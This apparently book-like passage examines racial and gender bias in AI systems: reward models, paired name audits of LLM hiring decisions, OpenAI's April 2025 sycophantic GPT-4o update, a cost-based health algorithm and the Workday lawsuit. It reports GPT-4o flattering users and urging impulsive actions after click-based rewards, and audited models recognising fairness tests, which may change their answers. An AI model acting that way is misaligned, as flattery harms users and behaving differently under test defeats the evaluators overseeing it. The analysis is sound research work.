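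Most preference training would cancel that average, because a bonus for every response to a prompt drops out of both the Bradley-Terry formula and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method the researchers used. GRPO compares each response only with others to the same prompt. The harm comes from a smaller difference within the result. Responses written for white prompts gained 0.33 points when scored under the white prompt instead of the Black one, while responses written for Black prompts gained 0.15. Relative to the Black prompt, the white prompt therefore favours responses written for white people by an extra 0.18 points. Training can act on that difference, which rewards a model for giving the two groups different answers.

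The same distinction applies to the evidence on dialect. Elle gave ten reward models the same correct answers to problems written in both Standard English and African American English. Eight of the models gave significantly different average scores for the two dialects, but the effects were small and changed direction with the task. Answers scored higher with Standard English prompts on algorithm problems, and with African American English prompts on logic and planning. Because the answers were identical, the difference is a bonus for the prompt, which training would cancel. It doesn't show whether a reward model ranks two answers differently when the question is in another dialect.

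Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, did test rankings. They used fixed rules to translate the prompts and responses in 1,843 preference pairs into African American Language (another name for the dialect), then ran 17 reward models on both versions. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower on the translations, and the drop was significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. A reward model correctly preferred a refusal in the mainstream English version, but preferred the response that gave a PIN in the translated version.

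The study also tested whether reward models generally score African American Language lower than mainstream English. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher when rules had produced the dialect version. On 2,365 pairs written by people, nine models scored the dialect higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no significant difference. The rules may have produced awkward sentences, since speakers of the dialect rated the naturalness of one set of translations at only about 3 out of 5. But most of the human texts were tweets, and the models scored them without a prompt. A general bias against the dialect in the scores is therefore unproven. The loss of accuracy is better supported, although it also depends on the translations.

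*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) found that reward models for generated images scored test images differently depending on the race and gender of the person shown. The differences mirrored real-world demographics, not the quality of the picture. The images often differed in other ways too, such as earrings or facial hair, so race and gender may not account for the whole difference.

### What pretraining contributes and what alignment adds

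A reward model can inherit bias from the language model it was built from, which has already learned from large amounts of text, so a biased reward model doesn't prove that the preference data were biased. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Their study isn't about race, but a racial association could survive preference training in the same way.

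Model performance also differs between dialects before alignment. Elle found that all nine pretrained models she tested were worse at predicting text in African American English than the same content in Standard English.

The closest evidence on race and occupation comes from *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much more probable a language model makes each job title after a text in African American English than after one in Standard English. Almost every model associated African American English with less prestigious jobs when the tweets in the two dialects also differed in content, so subject matter may confound that result. The overall pattern of hidden associations was present before alignment and hardly changed when the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's preference data with DPO and two other methods.

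Other comparisons of models before and after alignment mostly agree. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that later training largely preserved the biases of three model families and changed their strength modestly. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) found that later training made models assume more often that a worker was female, in all kinds of occupation, but stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted. In simulated hiring with ten models, Bone and colleagues found a consistent change for age but not for race. Aligned models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to choose older applicants. In the one family whose intermediate versions they could test, this change came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

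There is also evidence that alignment can add bias. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a small model only on conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it for 1,000 steps against the Skywork reward model. To compare responses written for different groups, they swapped the words for race or gender and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before training against the reward model, the two sets scored about equally. Afterwards, responses scored higher under the prompt for the group they were written for. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions also grew. Comparing the same model before and after gives good evidence that the training caused these changes. It doesn't settle whether the training increased bias in general, because on another benchmark the trained model looked less biased than it had at the start. It also doesn't show that the bias came from the preference data, because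 the reward model could have inherited its sensitivity to race from its own pretraining.

Kumar and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the preference data. Before training on Reddit votes, their language models had different preferences among the racial sentences. Afterwards, their preferences became similar and they generally favoured "I am black.", which is hard to explain by pretraining alone. But the researchers had to test the models differently before this training, by asking them to name the better response, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. People also rarely begin an answer by stating their race, and the study did not establish which features of the votes produced the preference.

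The evidence that preference data add racial bias is therefore weak, especially for bias about occupations. None of these studies trained reward models from the same pretrained model on two sets of preferences, one with a racial pattern in careers and one without. That experiment would show how much of the bias comes from the preferences.

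## Paired audits: changing only the applicant's name

Records of past hiring rarely show whether an employer treated two equally good applicants differently, because the records leave out things the employer knew. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, explain that two workers who look alike to a researcher may have looked very different to the person hiring. A paired audit avoids this problem by inventing the applicants. The investigator submits applications that are identical except for one attribute, such as the name, and compares the decisions.

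### Invented applicants and real employers

Researchers had previously trained pairs of people, one from a minority and one white, to apply for the same jobs. But two people never match in every way an employer might notice, and these testers knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan instead answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. Within each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

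Résumés with white names led to a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap can be read as causal. The two groups of résumés had almost the same average experience (7.86 and 7.83 years) and the same share of college degrees, and randomisation also tends to balance characteristics that nobody measured. In a causal graph, no arrow runs from qualifications to the name, so qualifications can't confound the comparison.

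*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reported a much larger experiment. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, with four pairs of Black and white names for each job. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Because the researchers applied to as many as 125 jobs at each company, they could also see which companies the gap came from. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, so the average gap describes most individual employers poorly.

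Both experiments measured whether an employer got in touch, not who was hired or what they were paid. Bertrand and Mullainathan add that newspaper advertisements leave out jobs people find through friends and relatives, the route that mattered in the careers assistant example.

### The same application under two names

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so field experimenters have to send different résumés and compare averages. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so an investigator can have it judge the same application under both names. This comes close to observing both potential outcomes for the same case.

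*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used this design on 14 models. The researchers took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name. The researchers told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview, with one applicant per request.

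Let b be the number of pairs in which only the applicant with the white name gets a yes, c the number in which only the applicant with the Black name does, and n the number of pairs. All the other pairs contribute a difference of zero, so the average effect of the name is

gap = (b − c) / n

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443. The gap is therefore 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

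McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce such an imbalance. It ignores the 22,628 pairs in which both applicants got the same answer, because they carry no information about which name did better. If names made no difference on average, each of the remaining 1,396 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 698 would favour the white name. The test statistic is

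(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance isn't a plausible explanation for 186. Random variation in a model's answers produces mismatched pairs in both directions equally often, which increases b + c but leaves b − c the same on average, so it doesn't bias the test.

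The test assumes that pairs are independent, but four pairs that share a job posting may not be. Gao and colleagues therefore also calculated a confidence interval by resampling whole postings. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the interval is 1.82 to 2.43 points.

All 13 later models had a gap in the other direction, though it was often very small. The table shows seven of the 14 models, and a positive gap means the model favoured white names.

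| Model | Released | Yes answers | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | 52% | 428 | 467 | −0.16 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
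| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

Seven of the later models significantly favoured Black names even after a correction for testing 14 models. Two more did so only without the correction, and four showed no significant gap.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is almost the same as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. (Gao and colleagues give the human figure as 1.6 points, which is not the overall gap that Kline and colleagues reported.) The similarity is partly superficial, because the employers contacted a quarter of applicants and the model approved nine in ten. When nearly all applicants are approved, rejection rates are more informative, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names.

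Names can also influence a model's answers when the gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two applicants in 2,803 pairs (12%), but the differences nearly cancelled. Some may come from reactions to particular names that have nothing to do with race, and others may come from instability. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero and treated the answers as fixed, but a model can still answer an identical request differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites measurements in which repeating a clinical prompt changed the decision in 2.5% to 23.7% of cases, depending on the model. Without repeated runs of the same applications, we can't tell how much of the 12% the names caused.

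### Whether alignment reversed the gap

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first pushed models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality as methods improved. The gap within each model is an experimental result, but this explanation is an observational inference, because nobody assigned alignment methods to models at random. Models from different years also differ in size, developer and pretraining data, any of which could affect how they respond to names.

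The panel's only model from 2023 is GPT-3.5-turbo, so comparing older and newer models means comparing it with all the others. GPT-3.5-turbo had gone through preference training, so its gap can't be explained simply by a lack of alignment. Release date is also a poor guide to the size of the gap among the later models. The two Llama models in the table came out four months apart, and one has a gap nearly twenty times as large as the other's.

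As further support, Gao and colleagues note that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, as one would expect if a single alignment process caused both. But this pattern also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model that significantly favoured white names or men. Across the 13 models with results for both race and gender, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 without GPT-3.5-turbo.

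A better test would compare the same model before and after alignment. The simulated hiring study by Bone and colleagues, described earlier, did this with ten models and found no consistent change for race. Alignment may still explain the reversal in some model families, but comparing finished models from different years can't show that it does.

### Forty thousand requests and no confirmed gap

Audits of language models have often contradicted one another, possibly because they pose their questions differently. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) checked whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage.

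The study used 12 basic applications in each field and attached 40 names to each, chosen to signal four racial groups and two genders. Five models, all from 2026, rated the applications from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions, and ranked them in groups of four. Three fields, three formats and four comparisons (Black, Hispanic and Asian names against white ones, and women against men) made 36 planned contrasts. The main study and its follow-ups took 40,726 requests.

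Because about two of 36 tests could be significant by chance, Vohra and Ravikiran used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among results reported as significant. None of the 36 contrasts remained significant after the correction. The predicted reversal between rating and ranking did not appear either.

This contradicts Gao and colleagues less than it seems to. In the hiring ratings, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The difference is not statistically significant after the correction, but it is in the same direction as the gaps in most of the models Gao and colleagues tested. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 points, and its interval stayed within about half a point of zero. That gap is smaller than the one in the other audit, where the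 13 later models favoured Black names by an average of 0.8 points.

The number of applications may explain some of the difference. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only if the applicant is close to the borderline. Gao and colleagues generated thousands of profiles, some of which were bound to be borderline, whereas 12 applications may include very few. The audits also had only one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. Neither audit provides evidence that current models generally favour white names in hiring, and both are consistent with a small preference for Black names.

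The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their names. When models ranked four applications of varying quality, the one listed first gained 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between these two figures is within the range of chance. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first would have found a racial gap even if the models had ignored race.

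Vohra and Ravikiran came close to making a similar mistake. In one check they reworded the instructions and found that applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower. This happened because of how they had assigned the names. If someone assigns four names in rotation to two applications, the first application only ever gets the first and third names. The check had a more complicated version of this problem, so Black and white names ended up on different applications, and race was confounded with qualifications, which audits exist to prevent. The applications given Black names in the check had averaged 2.96 in the main study, and those given white names had averaged 3.39. When the researchers compared the names on the same applications, the new wording changed the racial gap by 0.01 points.

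### Models that recognise the test

An audit works only if the test doesn't change the behaviour it measures. Four identical applications under four names would be unusual in ordinary hiring, so a model may respond as it learned to respond to questions about fairness. According to *FairFund-Bench*, alignment training leads models to give unbiased answers to obvious comparisons like this one, but prompts that look like real requests can bring out the bias that alignment was supposed to suppress. The benchmark therefore includes disguised comparisons in which the applications also differ in other ways.

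Vohra and Ravikiran tested how often models notice that they are being tested. They showed each model one of its own earlier requests and asked what the request was for. When the applications differed only in the racial signal of the name, models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, and they had ranked all the candidates equal in every such case. But the results were the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models may have given equal ranks because they recognised a test, or because the applications were equally good. This format therefore can't reveal a hidden preference or rule one out.

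For disguised comparisons, only 2% of the models' own descriptions mentioned fairness or bias. When a fairness test was one of five possible answers, the models chose it 70% of the time. They also chose it for 74% of control requests, which contained no racial comparison, so the multiple-choice question mostly measured how readily the models picked that option.

The relevant result for the audit by Gao and colleagues is that when models judged one applicant at a time, none of their own descriptions of the request mentioned a fairness test. This format therefore seems to hide the audit fairly well, although a model's description of a request is only indirect evidence of what influenced its answer. *FairFund-Bench* found larger disparities in disguised comparisons, but Vohra and Ravikiran found none that remained after correction in theirs, so it is still unclear how much less bias models show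 when they recognise a test.

### What a name carries besides race

Randomising names separates their effect from that of qualifications, but it can't isolate the effect of race because names also suggest other things, such as social class, age or a foreign background.

Bertrand and Mullainathan examined class by looking up the education of mothers whose babies had the names in their experiment. In Massachusetts, 84% of white girls had mothers who had completed high school, compared with an average of 92% for the white female names in the experiment. For Black girls, the figure was 70% overall and 61% for the names in the experiment. Employers could therefore have been reacting partly to class. If so, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks within each racial group. But the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative in all four combinations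 of race and gender, ranging from almost zero for white men to about −0.6 for Black men.

This is useful evidence that class is not the whole explanation, but it is weak because each combination had only eight or nine names and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The number of names also matters because callback rates for the Black female names alone ranged from 2.2% for Aisha to 9.6% for Ebony. An audit that used one name for each race could have found a much larger or smaller gap depending on the names chosen, even if it sent thousands of applications.

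Names can also fail to convey race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues asked three models to guess users' race. When the only clue was a distinctively Black first name, GPT-5.2 guessed that the user was Black 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so 5% to 11% of the time. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, both models guessed correctly more than 99% of the time.

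Suppose a model treats Black applicants differently only when it registers their race, and it does so from a name one time in five. An audit based on names would then find one fifth of the gap that an explicit statement of race would produce. Multiplying the result by five would be risky because a model can also react to a name or a dialect without linking it to race. One of the models, OLMo-2, never identified users as Black from African American English, yet its answers differed more between that dialect and Standard English than the other two models' answers did.

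### Different cues and different verdicts

Tonneau and colleagues' main experiment compared four ways of signalling race in requests for medical, legal and salary advice: a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit statement. They used 14.8 million prompts, and the correct advice never depended on race or gender. They tested three models on each kind of advice, which gave them nine cases in which to compare the cues.

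In eight of the nine cases, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race got the better outcome, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. An auditor who used a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority and usually showed gaps close to zero, while results based on dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine cases. A model that passes a name audit could therefore still treat users differently based on how they write.

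More realistic cues tend to change more features of the prompt at once. Translating a request into African American English alters its grammar, vocabulary and reading level as well as its racial signal. The reading level of the prompt helped predict the answers in all nine cases. If a dialect changes the advice, its speakers get different advice whatever the mechanism, but the auditor can't conclude that the model reacted to race. A name isolates the racial signal better but represents fewer of the ways a system learns about its users.

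Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues separated two such influences for gender in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026). They turned each of 2,484 anonymous résumés into 12 versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave higher estimates for the men's versions on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the men's and women's versions differed in wording as well as in the name. The men's used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic", to imitate how people often describe men and women.

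The researchers then took 300 of the résumés, swapped the names and the wording separately, and tested four models on the results. The table shows how each swap changed the model's salary estimate when it acted as an ordinary recruiter.

| Model | Man's name, title and pronouns | Wording typical for men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
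| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

In three models, both the name line and the wording raised the estimate. In GPT-4o-mini, the wording accounts for the whole advantage, since the estimated effect of the name line is not distinguishable from zero. This helps explain why Keita and colleagues found that the model estimated higher salaries for men, while Gao and colleagues, who changed only the names, found that it approved women for interviews 1.85 percentage points more often. The two audits also tested different decisions, so wording may not be the only reason.

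The race results in the same study are less consistent and harder to interpret. When the models acted as ordinary recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between racial groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. Each group's résumés also included a clause about memberships or languages, and some of these might look relevant to a job, so Keita and colleagues don't attribute the differences to race alone.

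The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the cue. Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the job advertisement instead of the résumé. Six small models gave non-white candidates lower scores when the advertisement used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" than when it used inclusive language. The profiles stated each candidate's race, and the researchers identified this label as the main cause of the effect. An audit with neutral advertisements could have missed this effect. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning had no detectable effect. These results are compatible because asking for cultural fit gives a model a new criterion to apply, while a paraphrase does not.

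### What a null result rules out

An audit that finds no significant gap limits how large the gap can be, and the limit depends on the number of pairs. When b and c are nearly equal, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by about

1.96 × √(b + c) / n

For GPT-5.4-mini, b + c is 1,775 and n is 24,024, which gives a margin of error of 0.34 points. Its gap is therefore between about half a point in favour of Black names and 0.2 points in favour of white ones. This rules out a gap close to the 2.1 points found among human employers, but not one of 0.2 points, which would mean 2,000 fewer interviews for every million applications from people with Black names.

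With only 500 pairs and the same share of mismatched answers, the interval would extend 2.4 points each way. An audit that small could therefore find no significant gap even if the model discriminated as much as those employers do.

Young and Matthews show how much the limit can vary within a single project. They changed patients' race and sex in descriptions of painful conditions, using either labels or names. In their larger study, none of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction, and every difference in the models' pain ratings was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. But their first study, which used six cases, could not exclude racial or sex differences of about 20 percentage points in decisions to give strong opioids. They rightly report that they detected no difference in the opioid decisions, without claiming to have proved that there is none.

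Vohra and Ravikiran also tested whether their method could detect known gaps by adding artificial ones to the medical triage rankings. They measured an added gap of half a rank as 0.48 and a quarter of a rank as 0.19, but they could not distinguish gaps of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero. The largest ranking penalty in *FairFund-Bench* was 0.067 of a rank, which is within the range they could not detect. After collecting 12,000 more judgments, they could exclude a penalty of that size for Black applicants in hiring, but not in lending or triage.

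### From an effect to its source

A paired audit estimates P(yes | do(name)) for a finished model, in the notation used for the rental listings. The investigator sets the name and keeps the model fixed. Finding out whether a set of hiring records or preference pairs caused the gap would require changing the training data and comparing the resulting models.

Different training histories can produce the same audit result. A model might favour white names because of biased hiring decisions in its training data, associations in its pretraining text or a biased reward model. A gap of zero is just as ambiguous. The model may never have learned to link names with suitability, or alignment may have taught it an opposing tendency that happens to cancel the link in the audit's format. Models with these two histories would look alike in the audit but might behave differently if the cue or the task changed.

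Because the paired applicants have identical qualifications, an audit also can't detect inequality that arises through those qualifications, as with the careers assistant that used referrals. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit that found small biases linked to names in recruitment models, used 572 CVs and 11 job descriptions to test how the models respond to altered CVs. It cautions that the results don't show what happens to real applicants or establish that any model is fair for hiring. The number of people who lose an interview also depends on who applies, how many places there are and what recruiters do with a model's output.

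## What deployed systems have shown

Tests with invented applicants can show how a model responds to a name, but not how a deployed system affects the people who depend on it. Most evidence about those effects comes from case reports, each about a single system that failed or that someone accuses of failing. People often claim more about a case than the report documents.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

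In April 2025 GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI rolled out an update to the model on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

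The update combined several changes, including fresher data, an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changes to memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

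There is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the flattery. OpenAI controlled which version people got, the behaviour began with the new version, and the company reports more balanced answers after it restored the old one. How much the thumbs reward contributed is unknown. Measuring that would require training two versions that differed only in that reward and scoring both for sycophancy, and OpenAI reports no such comparison in either statement. OpenAI had tested the changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial. But its deployment tests did not measure sycophancy, so those results are little evidence about flattery.

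Even with such a comparison, the answer would depend on the other changes. Suppose the original model flatters in 10% of cases, the main reward lowers a flattering answer's score by 0.3, and the thumbs reward raises it by 0.2. Suppose the rest of the update also cuts the main reward to 60% of its strength. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the penalised problem described earlier gives these results.

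| Main reward | Thumbs reward | Net reward for flattery | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength | No | −0.30 | 0.6% |
| 60% strength | No | −0.18 | 1.8% |
| Full strength | Yes | −0.10 | 3.9% |
| 60% strength | Yes | +0.02 | 11.9% |

In this invented example, the thumbs reward adds about 3 percentage points of flattery when the main reward is at full strength and about 10 when it is weakened. The model flatters more than it did originally only when both changes are made. OpenAI's account, in which changes that looked harmless alone did damage together, would fit this pattern, but it would also fit others, including one in which the thumbs reward had little effect.

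### What the A/B test could and could not establish

OpenAI had also given the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked the new version.

That finding may well have been correct, because a large enough A/B test can estimate

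P(thumbs-up | do(new version)) − P(thumbs-up | do(old version))

This is a causal effect on approval. Randomising the versions can't show whether approval is a valid measure of benefit, meaning whether changes in approval correspond to changes in benefit.

In a hypothetical example, users ask a chatbot about their plans, half of which are bad. The old version praises the good plans and criticises the bad ones, while the new version praises them all. Users click thumbs-up 80% of the time after praise and 50% of the time after criticism, so approval is 65% for the old version and 80% for the new one. An A/B test with 1,000 users on each version would estimate the gain at about 15 points, give or take 4. But the 500 or so people with bad plans on the new version would no longer get a warning, and the test would not detect this loss however many users it included.

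As with raters who are swayed by flattery, the mistake is to assume that what causes approval also causes benefit. This assumption may have been a reasonable approximation before the update, since OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Using the clicks as a reward makes the approximation less reliable, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Another reason the A/B test was a poor safeguard is that its measures included thumbs clicks, which were also part of the training reward. If training had taught the model to earn clicks by flattering people, this would have counted as an improvement in the test. Loghmani's validation records had a similar weakness, since they shared a confounder with the training records.

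The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, although nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy in particular. The offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts before release, looked generally good. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against these favourable measurements and launched the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' impressions were imprecise, but they concerned the model's behaviour, whereas the clicks measured users' reactions to it.

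OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help where people discover that they received bad advice. It helps less where they never find out, because someone whose chatbot encouraged a needless quarrel may go on blaming the other person. (Only some users click either button, so the feedback also has a selection problem.)

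The company published no measurement of how much more sycophantic the model had become or how many people it harmed. Its admission is still credible evidence that the behaviour changed, since it had little reason to exaggerate its own failure.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

An outcome measure can also be less valid for one group than for another. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied the best-known example, a health-care algorithm, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind covered about 200 million people a year.

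The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their medical costs in the next. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those with somewhat lower scores. The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients with their medical records.

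The score worked as a prediction of cost. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

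The two findings are compatible because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 less per year. Suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for people who can easily see a doctor and $1,600 for people who can't. A predicted cost of $8,000 then means four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Predicting cost more accurately would not remove that difference.

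To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained new models on the same records and changed only the outcome the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Nobody has published a similar comparison for GPT-4o's reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In a separate simulation, the researchers estimated how far the original algorithm was from treating equally sick patients equally. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The share of Black patients selected for help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients actually had, which a real model would have to predict, so a new label alone would probably not produce the whole increase.

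The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on a national dataset of about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. News reports identified the manufacturer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the findings in October 2019.

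The evidence is unusually strong for a case report because the researchers could compare scores, costs and illness for the same people and could also change the label. The reasons spending differed are less certain. Poorer access, less trust in doctors and unequal treatment by doctors could all contribute, and the records don't separate their effects. The study also did not measure how much the extra help would have improved the excluded patients' health.

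Cost is a reasonable label for an insurer that wants to forecast its spending, but illness is a better one for a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients. A hospital that wants to do the most good would need to know how much the programme would improve each patient's health, which is the difference between two potential outcomes: the patient's health with the programme and without it. Records of illness or cost don't contain this difference, and some very sick patients may gain little from another appointment.

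### The claims against Workday

The health-care study used an algorithm's scores and the records of the people it scored. No comparable evidence is public for Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, and *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Judge Rita F. Lin, 2024) sets out his allegations. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could signal his race. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools rely on biased training data. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) quotes a more specific claim that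 the algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. If so, the software could reproduce the selection in past hiring. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026), relaying Reuters, notes that Workday disputes this claim and denies wrongdoing.

In July 2024 Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the claims of disparate impact continue. Disparate impact claims concern practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. At that stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they make a plausible case. In May 2025 the court applied a similarly lenient standard when it allowed the plaintiffs to notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that a specific practice caused a significant disparity.

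In June 2026, a judge decided which claims against Workday could go ahead, as the employment lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. One of these claims was that screening tools can use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. The ruling did not approve a class action, though some accounts treat it that way. Gao and colleagues, for instance, write that the judge ruled that Workday must face class-action claims. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to certify classes until September, and Workday opposed the request on 10 November. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the company's filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

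No court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. The facts alleged so far are weak evidence of a racial effect. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance of an offer, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. But one person's applications aren't independent, because they all include the same résumé. Someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time would have a 13% chance of getting none in 100 applications. People with long runs of rejection are also more likely to sue.

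A fast rejection suggests that the decision was automated, but does not show what it was based on. An employer could, for example, automatically reject everyone who lacks a required licence. Lin considered the number and timing of the rejections, together with the alleged bias in the training data, enough to make discrimination plausible. That is a reasonable basis for letting plaintiffs look for evidence, but estimating a causal effect requires much stronger evidence.

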